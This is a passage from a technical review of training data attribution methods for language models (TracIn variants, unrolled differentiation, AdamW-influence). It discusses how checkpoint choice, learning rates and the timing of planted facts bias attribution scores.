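Akyürek and colleagues chose checkpoints at roughly equal intervals of training loss, to favour periods when the loss fell quickly. Loss usually falls fastest near the start of training. Their three pretraining checkpoints all come from the first fifth of mT5's pretraining, which they say lasted 80,000 steps. A researcher who planted facts at several points in such a run and used these three checkpoints would score every fact at checkpoints saved before the model had seen most of them.

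Pruthi and colleagues had recommended this kind of selection. They advise against using checkpoints from the start of training, where the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, where the gradients are tiny. For their digit network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than the last checkpoint did. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows similar advice and keeps three checkpoints at large drops in validation loss. This kind of selection is sensible when the model trains repeatedly on the same examples. In a single pass, it can leave no checkpoint near a fact planted late in the run, when the loss is flat.

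Checkpoints can also be unevenly spaced if the researcher sums over every one available. Each Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints, of which 11 come from the first 512 steps and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. With equal weights, the first 512 steps would get 7% of the total weight but make up only 0.4% of training. Weighting each checkpoint by the number of steps it represents would correct this.

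Learning-rate weights also determine which part of training counts most. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints and a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak, the first five checkpoints hold 78% of the total weight and the last holds 2%, so gradients from early models dominate the score. TracInCP applies the same weights to every example, so this does not directly favour early examples. Step-by-step TracIn instead weights each example by the learning rate at its own step, which favours text seen while the rate is high, usually early in the run but after warmup.

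In a test on CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues found that TracIn detected mislabelled images about as well with equal checkpoint weights as with learning-rate weights, and took this as support for leaving the learning rate out. Their schedule cut the rate by a factor of ten at epochs 90, 180 and 240, so the first three of their nine checkpoints held about 90% of the learning-rate weight, compared with a third under equal weights. But the network trained on every image in every epoch, and the test compared each image only with itself. Neither condition holds for a fact planted once in a language model, so the result is weak support for leaving the learning rate out in that case.

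Many researchers avoid the choice by using only the last checkpoint, which *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) describes as common practice. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) both use the name TracIn for a score computed only at the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues' TrackStar also takes all its gradients from the finished model. With one checkpoint, the learning rate multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

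Isonuma and Titov checked estimates from the last checkpoint and from several checkpoints against the results of retraining. They trained a 125-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps on eight datasets, then measured the effect of leaving out each dataset. The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured effects when the datasets were the same size.

| Test text | Last checkpoint | Checkpoints every 10,000 steps |
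|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | −0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gender-biased sentences | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| False answers to questions | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Using several checkpoints improved results on two of the three tests and worsened them on the third, and the same was true when the datasets differed in size. Adding checkpoints therefore doesn't reliably bring the scores closer to the effect of removing training data. The experiment doesn't measure a preference for early or late text, because the model trained on a mixture of the datasets.

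### How well a nearby checkpoint represents a step

For single-pass training, a better approximation to TracIn uses only the checkpoint closest to the step at which the model trained on the text, with that step's learning rate. The score then depends on training order again. The approximation's accuracy depends on how much the model changes between that step and the checkpoint.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, provide evidence on this point, although they measure something other than TracIn. They define the contribution of a batch as the amount by which its update brings the model closer to the final parameters:

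contribution = ‖θ_T − θ_{s−1}‖² − ‖θ_T − θ_s‖²

The vertical bars denote the length of a vector. If an update reduces the squared distance from 100 to 98, its contribution is 2. To divide this among the texts in a batch, Nishida and colleagues assume training with the raw gradient, although the Pythia models they studied used an adaptive optimizer. The definition doesn't include any question or fact, so an update can move the weights towards their final values without improving the answer to a particular question, or improve that answer while moving the weights away from those values.

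Computing the exact contribution requires the parameters at every step, so Nishida and colleagues retrained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model over three intervals of 1,000 steps and saved the parameters at each step. They compared the exact contributions with estimates that used only the checkpoints at the start and end of each interval and the final model.

| Interval | Correlation with exact contributions |
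|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.62 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 |

The parameters change more between checkpoints early in training, so the same spacing gives a worse approximation there. This probably also holds for nearest-checkpoint TracIn, which replaces a step's gradients with those of a saved model. The lower correlation makes early scores noisier but does not by itself make them too high or too low. Noise can still put an early source at a disadvantage in a fact-tracing test, because the source has to outrank many irrelevant texts. Someone who plants facts early should save checkpoints more often in that part of training.

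For planted facts, it also matters whether the checkpoint comes before or after the model trains on them. Pruthi and colleagues use the first checkpoint after the example. By then the model has trained on the planted passage, so the passage's gradient may already have shrunk. Nishida and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each text's gradient at the checkpoint before the model trains on it, which seems the better choice for an injection test.

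In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Hardly any contributions were negative until about step 70,000. The share of texts with negative contributions then rose to about 6% at step 90,000 and to 8–10% near the end. The learning rate fell smoothly throughout this period, but the size of the contributions did not simply follow it.

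The decline in scores after about step 40,000 follows partly from how the score is defined, so it doesn't show that facts planted around that step have the most effect on the final model. Near the end of training, the parameters are already close to their final values, so no update can bring them much closer. The last update contributes exactly the square of its own length, which is tiny at a low learning rate. But in the Pythia models that Lesci and colleagues studied, memorization was strongest for the texts seen last.

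Nishida and colleagues also ran a TracIn-style analysis with held-out text from four subject areas. By their own measure, literature had contributed more at the start of training, and scientific and technical text had contributed more later. The TracIn-style scores did not consistently reproduce that change and depended heavily on the subject of the held-out text. Even a well-supported curve of overall contribution may therefore be a poor guide to when a model learns a particular fact.

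### What unit normalisation removes

Gradients differ greatly in length from text to text, and a long gradient can give an irrelevant text a high score. Many methods therefore divide each gradient by its length, which turns the product into a cosine:

cosine score = ∇L(q; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ) / (‖∇L(q; θ)‖ ‖∇ℓ(z; θ)‖)

Normalisation can improve results substantially. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, removing it lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 32.9 points with pretraining checkpoints, but only by 3.4 points with fine-tuning checkpoints, a drop within the noise. When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million web texts, normalisation raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252, out of a maximum of 1. It also raised the average tail-patch effect of the top texts from 0.04% to 1.95%. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant documents.

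Normalisation also removes one way for timing to affect the score. If saturation makes a passage's whole gradient ten times shorter, the cosine doesn't change. But normalisation also removes real differences in the size of the update, so the score no longer estimates a change in loss. For the two invented towns in the first section, with real effects of 0.1 and 0.3, a cosine could at best rank the passages correctly.

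Normalising a passage's gradient can fail to correct for saturation that affects only part of the passage. The gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the passage's tokens, and the tokens that state a planted fact may be a small share of them. Suppose the fact's tokens contribute a component of length 1 in the direction of the question's gradient, and the other tokens contribute a component of length 2 at a right angle to it. The cosine between the passage's gradient and the question's is then 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the model learns the fact and the fact's component shrinks to 0.1 while the other stays the same, the cosine drops to about 0.05, even though it normalises the whole gradient.

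This may partly explain why TrackStar, which normalises its gradients, still has trouble with very common facts. For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the training data, nearly 40% of its top texts stated the fact. The share was lower for facts that appeared at least 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues suggest saturation as one cause and ambiguous benchmark questions as another, but they did not test when the model had learned each fact.

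### Two planted facts under different variants

A simplified case shows how the choice of checkpoints can reverse the ranking. In it, a run uses a constant learning rate and saves a checkpoint after every tenth of training. The model trains on one planted passage 15% of the way through and on a similar passage about another town at 95%. For each fact, the product of the passage's gradient and the question's gradient is 1 until the model trains on the passage and 0.4 afterward.

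In one version of the case, the model keeps both facts equally well, so both products stay at 0.4. In the other, it gradually forgets the early fact, and that fact's product rises in equal steps from 0.4 at the 20% checkpoint back to 0.9 at the end. The table gives the late passage's score divided by the early one's. An unbiased method should return 1 when the model keeps both facts and more than 1 when it has mostly forgotten the early one.

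| Variant | Both facts kept | Early fact mostly forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step TracIn | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TracInCP, all ten checkpoints | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| TracInCP, first three checkpoints | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| TracInCP, last three checkpoints | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Final checkpoint only | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Final checkpoint, normalised, if whole gradients shrink | 1.0 | 1.0 |

TracInCP over the whole run scores the late passage higher even when both passages have the same effect on the final model. This estimator bias arises because the model had not yet learned the late fact at nine of the ten checkpoints. When the model forgets the early fact, the ratio of the late score to the early score falls, although the late passage's relative effect has grown. A researcher who found higher scores for late facts could easily mistake this bias for detection of true recency.

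A final-checkpoint score has the opposite problem. It favours the early passage because the model has forgotten most of it and so has more left to learn from it. Influence functions also favour the early passage, unless the curvature term happens to offset this. Normalisation can remove the preference, but the resulting score doesn't reflect the late passage's greater effect.

Step-by-step TracIn is correct when the model keeps both facts, but it over-credits the early passage when the model doesn't. A cosine schedule makes the contrast sharper. If the gradients were the same size, the early passage would score about nine times as high as the late one, because the learning rate is 95% of its peak at the early step and 11% at the late one. Weighting ten-checkpoint TracInCP by the same schedule barely changes its ratios, which become 1.9 and 1.6.

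The values 0.4 and 0.9 are assumptions, so the sizes of these ratios don't apply to real models. Their directions follow from the formulas as long as training on a fact shrinks its gradient and forgetting restores it. The ratios also leave out the differences in gradient direction that probably explain part of the results of Akyürek and colleagues. Neither they nor the teams of Pruthi, Chang, Isonuma or Nishida planted comparable facts at different steps and then compared the scores with the effect of removing each passage. Until someone does this for a given variant, a high score for a late fact is weak evidence that its timing gave it more influence.

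## Scoring examples by following the whole training run

Step-by-step TracIn measures a passage's effect only at the steps that train on it, so an early passage gets full credit for a gain that later training may have erased. Unrolling methods instead track the effect through every later step to the final model. In principle, they can therefore score early and late planted facts correctly on the same scale. But the more training follows a fact, the more computation its score takes, and the less accurate the score has been in tests that compare it with actual retraining.

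### Deriving SGD-influence

Hara and colleagues used the name SGD-influence for the exact effect of leaving an example out of a run trained with the raw gradient. Later papers use it for the linear approximation of that effect. To derive the approximation, give example z a weight of 1 − r in the batch at step s. Setting r to 0 leaves the run as it was, and setting r to 1 removes z. Let δ_k be the rate at which the parameters after step k change as r rises from 0. At step s only the example's own gradient depends on r, so

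δ_s = η_s ∇ℓ(z; θ_{s−1})

At every later step, both versions of the model train on the same batch. Their parameters differ slightly, so their gradients differ too, by about H_k δ_{k−1}. Each step subtracts η_k times the gradient, which gives

δ_k = δ_{k−1} − η_k H_k δ_{k−1} = (I − η_k H_k) δ_{k−1}

Repeating this up to step T and multiplying by the query's gradient gives the replay formula introduced with the removal effect. The formula has one factor (I − η_k H_k) for each step after s. It would reduce to the example's TracIn score for step s if these factors were dropped and the query's gradient were taken at step s instead of at the end of training.

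The result is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a tiny reduction in the example's weight. Using it to predict the effect of removing the example assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the reduction until the weight reaches zero. That assumption is reasonable for one text in a large batch, but the small error it introduces at each step can build up over a long run.

### Redundancy and forgetting

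The brackets shrink an early example's effect for two different reasons, and a model with one parameter can illustrate both. The parameter starts at 0. The text of a planted fact pulls it towards 1, and each training step moves it half the remaining distance, so the first step on the text moves it to 0.5. A second step on an identical text moves it to 0.75. Without the first text, it would have ended at 0.5. The first text's effect on the parameter has therefore halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, although the model has now learned the fact better than before.

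Now suppose the second text contradicts the first and pulls the parameter towards −1. The parameter ends at −0.25 with the first text and at −0.5 without it. The difference is again 0.25, but this time the model has lost everything it had learned. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a low removal effect on the parameters whether the model forgot a fact or learned it again from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish an example's loss of influence, which is greatest when later examples resemble it, from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what the model knew.

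Redundancy also makes it harder to estimate the effect of a planted fact that the model sees several times. After three identical showings, the parameter is 0.875. Removing any one of them lowers it to 0.75, so each has an effect of 0.125 and the three effects add up to 0.375. Removing all three lowers the parameter by the full 0.875. Adding up the SGD-influence scores of the separate showings would therefore understate their joint effect by more than half. Wang and colleagues add scores this way to estimate the effect of removing an image from every pass through the data, and they warn that summing over larger sets may be less accurate.

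### Data value embedding

Computing SGD-influence directly takes the parameters at every step and a multiplication by the curvature matrix for every step that follows. Wang and colleagues made it affordable for a language model with a method they call data value embedding. They separate the part of the formula that doesn't involve the query:

embedding(z) = (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) η_s ∇ℓ(z; θ_{s−1})

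Once these vectors exist, a question that arises after training needs only its own gradient and one dot product per training text.

The first step in computing the embeddings is to replace the curvature H_k with the sum of ∇ℓ(z′) ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ over the texts z′ in the batch. This matrix acts only along the gradients of those texts. A later text therefore reduces the effect of z if their gradients are similar, and doesn't change it if their gradients are orthogonal.

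This approximation is right on average when the model's probabilities match how often each token really occurs, but it can be far off for a single fact. For a choice between two tokens, the true curvature with respect to the model's raw score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token, while the squared gradient is (1 − p)². If a planted fact comes up again when p is already 0.9, the curvature is 0.09 but the squared gradient is only 0.01, about a ninth as large. The approximation then subtracts too little from the earlier showings' credit, so their scores are too high.

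With this form of curvature, the product of brackets becomes a recursion that runs backwards from the end of training:

embedding(z) = η_s ∇ℓ(z) − η_s Σ [∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)] embedding(z′), over all texts z′ seen after step s

Each gradient comes from the step at which the model trained on that text. For texts in the last step the sum is empty, so their embeddings are their gradients times the learning rate. The program then works backward to the first step. A running matrix M holds the sum of embedding(z′) ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ so far, so the program doesn't have to revisit later texts. Each new embedding is η_s (∇ℓ(z) − M ∇ℓ(z)).

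The recursion needs the gradient of every text at the step that trained on it, which would normally mean storing a vector the size of the model for each text. In a linear layer, though, the gradient consists of products of the layer's inputs and the derivatives at its outputs, both of which ordinary training already computes. Wang and colleagues randomly project both onto fewer dimensions, keep 1,024 numbers per layer, and treat the layers as if they didn't interact. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile (the text collection behind the Pythia models), the embeddings took 171 GB. Computing them on one GPU was about 16 times faster than an efficient implementation of influence functions, which has to recalculate every training gradient on the final model. Storage is proportional to the number of texts, so the whole Pile would take about 17 terabytes at the same settings.

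The direct evidence that the scores are accurate comes from much smaller models. Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with raw gradients for ten passes, then retrained it without each of 100 images in turn. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.82 when they removed an image from a single pass and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten.

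### Three phases in Pythia-410M

Wang and colleagues then used the embeddings to estimate how much each batch affected the final Pythia-410M model's loss on held-out text from the Pile. The estimated influence was very high at the start, for less than 4% of training. It then dropped and stayed low for a long period before rising gradually until the end. GPT-2 models trained from scratch on two datasets showed the same pattern.

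Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate, so their curve shows influence per unit of learning rate. Its late rise looks like true recency, but it doesn't establish that later examples had a larger total effect. In the ten-step example with a falling learning rate, the removal effect was 0.063 for an example at step 1 and 0.010 for one at step 10. Dividing these by their learning rates of 0.10 and 0.01 gives 0.63 and 1.00, so the curve would rise towards the end even though the actual effect fell by a factor of six.

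The Pythia-410M run used a warmup of 2,000 steps followed by cosine decay. If the decay ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate, the rate fell about ninefold between 10% and 95% of training. Influence per unit of learning rate would have to rise by the same factor to keep the total effect level. The early peak in influence needs the same correction because it coincides with the warmup, and at step 20 the learning rate was only about 1% of its maximum.

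Another reason to doubt the size of the early peak is that Wang and colleagues' formula assumes training on raw gradients. They attribute the peak to the large gradients at the start of training, which shrink quickly afterwards. But they trained the model with AdamW, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, and they also clipped large gradients, so the formula probably gives the first texts too much credit. They did not check the Pythia curve against retraining. Nishida and colleagues' measure of progress towards the final weights peaked in the middle of training instead.

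Wang and colleagues use the brackets to explain the basin and the late rise. After the first 2,000 steps, gradients change slowly, so texts start with similar effects, and the effects of earlier texts then shrink more. That part of the explanation agrees with results from Pythia and Hubble, which retained late text best despite its lower learning rate. But the late rise disappeared when Wang and colleagues continued training an already pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile. An experimenter who plants facts by continuing to train a finished model therefore can't assume that the three phases apply.

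They also tried choosing better training batches in different parts of the run, which tests the phases without relying on the scores. Choosing batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from choosing them throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. This is decent evidence that the choice of data matters less in the basin, at least for general loss. A planted fact is different because no other batch can supply it.

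One of their examples is closer to fact tracing. They trained GPT-2 for three passes over Wikipedia articles and used an exact copy of one training text, about a military video game, as the query. That training text had the highest influence after the second and third passes, but after the first pass a related text about the history of war ranked above it. They attribute this to the matching text's position in the basin. If so, even a method that accounts for training order may not rank the planted text first, and that ranking may be correct.

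### Splitting the run into segments

Many developers have kept only a handful of checkpoints and no record of individual gradients. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method designed for this situation. Earlier work saved storage by unrolling only the last pass through the data, which leaves out all earlier training. SOURCE approximates the whole run, using six checkpoints in the paper's experiments.

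It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the average curvature and the learning rate as constant within each one. Suppose that segment j has K_j steps, an average learning rate η̄_j, an average curvature H̄_j and an average gradient ḡ_j for the example. The many brackets in that segment then combine into a single factor:

carry_j = exp(−η̄_j K_j H̄_j)

The example's contribution from within the segment is

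own_j = (1/N) (I − carry_j) H̄_j⁻¹ ḡ_j

where N is the number of training examples. SOURCE multiplies each segment's contribution by the carry factors of all later segments and adds up the results.

The carry factor is much smaller along directions in parameter space with high curvature. In a segment of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, a change keeps exp(−5), or 0.7%, of its size along a direction with curvature 5, and 90% along a direction with curvature 0.1. An early fact therefore survives to the extent that it changed the model along flat directions. Bae and colleagues show that an influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment, so it leaves out the shrinkage from later segments.

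SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods on regression, image and text tasks. Its advantage was largest for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. But most of those tests average over retrained models with different random data orders. SOURCE's formula for an example's contribution also assumes that the example is equally likely to appear at any step.

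For a fact planted once, an experimenter would have to keep only the contribution from the segment that contains the injection step. SOURCE would still treat two facts planted in the same segment alike, even if the learning rate changed between them. With three equal segments and a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak, the last segment has an average learning rate of 18% of the peak, while the actual rate falls from 33% to 10%. SOURCE can separate early injections from late ones only if they fall in different segments, so an experimenter should place the segment boundaries between the injection steps.

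### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative itself, without these approximations. Their method starts with the query's gradient at the final model and works backwards through the run. At each step it records how sensitive the query's loss is to the weight of each example in the batch. It then uses the loss's sensitivity to the state after the step to compute its sensitivity to the state before the step. The state includes the parameters and AdamW's running averages. An algorithm called REPLAY keeps only about log T saved states and recomputes the others as needed.

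The predictions are accurate when the experimenter fixes the data order and removes little data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma. Accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the calculation is a linear extrapolation from a tiny change in the examples' weights.

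MAGIC uses three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the full calculation must be repeated for each query. This makes it inefficient for many injection tests. With 100 questions and five injection steps, it would use as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs. Retraining once for each step, without the facts planted at that step, would take five partial runs and measure the real effect of each group on all 100 questions.

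*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so sending a weighted sum of several queries' gradients back through the run returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. The paper's two algorithms select which sums to measure and reconstruct the separate scores from fewer backward passes, each paired with a forward pass through the derivatives. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, both algorithms did better than existing methods at the same budget. The savings are greatest when the queries have similar influence patterns, so they may be smaller for queries about unrelated invented facts.

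MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Standard training often fails this condition, so Ilyas and Engstrom train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting model. Nothing before that point receives a score, so the injection step can't be at the very beginning of the run.

### Correcting for AdamW

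SGD-influence and data value embedding both assume raw-gradient training, although nearly all the language models they might apply to use AdamW or something similar. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW. An example's gradient enters both running averages, so removing the example changes later updates directly as well as through the parameters. AdamW-influence therefore follows three changes at once. Leaving out AdamW's correction for the first few steps, they are

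δm_k = β₁ δm_{k−1} + (1 − β₁) H_k δ_{k−1}

δv_k = β₂ δv_{k−1} + 2(1 − β₂) g_k ⊙ H_k δ_{k−1}

δ_k = (1 − η_k λ) δ_{k−1} − η_k (D_k δm_k − S_k δv_k)

δ is again the change in the parameters, and δm and δv are the changes in the running averages of the gradient and its square. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly those averages change, g_k is the batch's gradient, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. D_k and S_k come from differentiating AdamW's division by the square root of v. The factor 1 − η_k λ is the weight-decay shrinkage that produces the averaging coefficients, so the formula includes the effects of both weight decay and curvature.

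Deng and colleagues compared the two methods with the results of removing single examples and replaying the run. The table gives rank correlations.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
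| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in most of these cases. Both methods use the same curvature approximation, so the improvement comes mainly from matching the optimizer. This is strong evidence that scores built on raw gradients, including the Pythia-410M curve, contain substantial error.

The correction triples the computation and the memory for the running matrix. It also rules out random projection, because AdamW rescales each parameter separately and a projection would mix them. Deng and colleagues instead kept a small random subset of the parameters and, for the language models, averaged the scores over ten such subsets.

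The runs were also very short, with fewer than 100 steps for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama. Llama's warmup was set to 100 steps, so its learning rate rose throughout the run and never reached the value in the table. Neither model went through the long learning-rate decay that makes timing difficult in pretraining.

### Accuracy for early examples

Even with the right optimizer, the scores become less reliable as more training follows the example. Deng and colleagues measured this on two small networks for handwritten digits by comparing the predicted change in the final parameters with the actual change after retraining. The error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. For examples near the end of training, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested. Correcting the optimizer removed a larger share of the error late in the run than early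 on. For early examples, most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of removing an example as linear.

They derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining. At each step, it adds a term proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the change the example has caused so far, so an example that has already moved the parameters a long way picks up error faster. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so it could help experimenters decide which early scores to distrust. The evidence again comes only from the digit networks.

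Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested the exact derivative on language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps, the sensitivities grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. Over the whole run, growth of 0.4% per step compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, but the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. The backward pass reaches the start of training last, so the missing scores presumably belong to the earliest texts.

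The real difference between two training runs can't grow by such a factor, so the linear approximation must have failed well before the numbers overflowed. Limiting the size of the sensitivities made all the scores finite, but their rank correlation with retraining was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, neither distinguishable from chance. Each correlation was calculated from just 12 retrained subsets, which could be too few to detect a weak relationship.

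The same method worked well over short stretches. Lee and colleagues restarted a 152-million-parameter model from four checkpoints, trained it for another 100 steps each time, and scored only the new data. The median correlation was about 0.99 in three of these windows and 0.86 in the fourth, where the model was just starting to solve the test problems. For the 86-million-parameter model, with batches of 256 sequences, the median ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Windows with smaller batches also did worse, but they often had more steps, so the effects of batch size and step count are hard to separate.

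A simple product of gradients at the start of the window did much worse on the same tests, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.21. Following the training steps is therefore worthwhile when there are few of them. But the tests measure the effect on the model 100 steps later, so they don't show what remains at the end of pretraining, except for a fact planted in the last 100 steps.

These results seem to conflict with a proof by Wang and colleagues that the error of SGD-influence stays below a fixed limit however long the run is. The proof assumes that the peak learning rate shrinks as runs get longer and that the curvature falls steadily during training, which together limit the total factor by which later steps can amplify a change. The growth in Lee and colleagues' run shows that a real language model trained with AdamW can behave very differently.

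Unrolling methods thus represent the order of training correctly, but they lose accuracy for facts planted early, where accuracy matters most in an injection test. A fact planted a tenth of the way through a 50,000-step run has 45,000 steps after it, hundreds of times more than in the tests where these methods worked. The lower accuracy may come from random errors rather than estimator bias, and random errors could cancel when averaged over many facts planted at the same step. Neither Deng et al. nor Lee et al. measured whether the average score at a given step is too high or too low. In a fact-tracing test, though, random errors alone can push early sources down the ranking. The method would then find late facts more often, even if it gave early and late facts the right credit on average.

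## Whether late-planted facts can stand in for knowledge learned early

Planting every fact late avoids the long stretches of later training that make early facts hard to score. But if an attribution method does well on late facts, it may work in general, or late facts may just be easy to trace.

### The case for planting late

A fact planted early may leave nothing to attribute by the end of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each. For each of eight random seeds, they did one ordinary run and three in which they replaced a single row of the 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. Fifty steps later, loss on the invented-person passage was 0.039 lower in the models that had seen it than in those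 that had seen the real-person passage. The corresponding difference for the real-person passage was 0.044. At the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009, neither distinguishable from zero.

The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the invented person than for the real one. For the invented person, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025, so the initial difference of 0.039 very probably shrank. For the real person that threshold was 0.079, so the whole initial difference could have persisted without being detected. In either case, an experimenter can't judge an attribution score for a passage whose real effect is too small to measure.

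Late planting also makes retraining much faster. Each of these runs took 9.8 hours, but an altered run that branched off from the ordinary one 95% of the way through would have taken about half an hour.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so experimenters can change one property of the data at a time, which helps to explain why a method fails. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on each version of their invented facts, with three random seeds per version. Some versions had more documents per fact, and others had distractors, which copied the format of the test questions but described something else. Distractors reduced the recall of TRAK to almost zero. Doing this with full pretraining runs would take far too much compute.

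The best argument for late planting is that comparisons between methods may hold even if the absolute results don't. If early facts are harder to trace by a similar amount for every method, the method that wins on late facts should also win on early ones. Yu and colleagues have some evidence that improvements carry over between tests. Replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], helped on their invented facts, and on the real facts of FTRACE-TREX it improved the retraining results of all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times. But the models in both tests learned their facts in fine-tuning, so these results don't show whether improvements on late facts carry over to early ones.

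This improvement may depend on when the fact was planted. The negative log-odds removes the factor of 1 − p that causes saturation, so a token's gradient grows 100-fold at p = 0.99 but only doubles at p = 0.5. A late fact to which the model assigns high probability would therefore gain much more than an early one that it has partly forgotten.

Comparisons between families of methods are even less reliable. BM25 did well on Yu and colleagues' facts, which contain distinctive words, but when Jiao and colleagues corrupted labels consistently to break the overlap in wording, attribution methods beat it. If the order of methods can change between two late tests, there is little reason to assume it would hold for early facts, especially since TracInCP and final-checkpoint scores can err in opposite directions.

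### The state of the model

A fact planted late in training reaches a model that has already learned grammar, dates and the usual form of an encyclopedia entry. A passage seen early in training teaches some of these things along with the fact, and part of its effect on a later answer may come from this other learning.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues gave two 86-million-parameter models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. One had first trained on code and the other on web text. The code-trained model then solved 130 of 200 held-out problems, while the model trained on web text solved 26. Within short windows of the arithmetic phase, attribution scores correlated with retraining results at 0.996 and 0.995 for the two models. But the scores covered only the steps inside each window, so they did not measure the effect of the earlier code training. Attribution of late data can therefore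 be accurate and still miss the earlier data that helped the model learn from it.

The starting model is often even further from an early checkpoint than this. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues planted their articles in models that were already instruction-trained. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows that planting documents in such models makes the models treat unrelated invented entities as real, an effect the paper calls reality drift. It proposes instead training a small set of added weights on the pretrained checkpoint, then adding the resulting update to the instruction-trained model.

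Reality drift could make the ground truth of an injection test less clear. If the planted documents together make a model more likely to answer questions about invented towns, each of them has some real influence on the answer about any one town. This makes the planted documents easier to distinguish from the rest of the data, but makes the true source harder to pick out among them.

Attribution methods probably get inflated results on late facts because the model's parameters change little between a late injection and the end of the run. Gradients from the final checkpoint therefore resemble those from the step that trained on the fact. For an early fact, the two sets of gradients may be very different.

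### Influence that changes sign during training

The effect of an example can change direction as well as size while a model develops. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied this with the Bayesian influence function. (This is a different group from the one behind *MathaMAGICal*.) The method samples many sets of parameters near a checkpoint, favouring those that fit the data well, and records how the losses on two examples vary together:

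influence(z, q) = −Cov(ℓ(z; θ), L(q; θ))

A negative value is helpful here, because it means that giving z more weight lowers the loss on q. The influence function given earlier uses the opposite sign convention. The calculation works at any checkpoint. If the checkpoint was saved before the model trained on z, the result estimates the effect of introducing z at that stage.

Their theory predicts the largest changes when a model is moving from one solution to another. Suppose a share π of the sampled parameters belongs to the new solution. The covariance then contains the term

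π(1 − π) Δ_z Δ_q

where Δ_z and Δ_q are the changes in average loss on z and q between the two solutions. If the new solution lowers the loss on z by 2 and on q by 1, the term is 0.5 halfway through the transition and 0.18 when π is 0.1. If the new solution raises the loss on q by 1 instead, the term is −0.5 halfway through, and z can switch from helping q to harming it.

Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues first tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it once it began to separate mammals from birds. The Bayesian estimate, an exact derivation and retraining without the dog all gave curves of similar shape.

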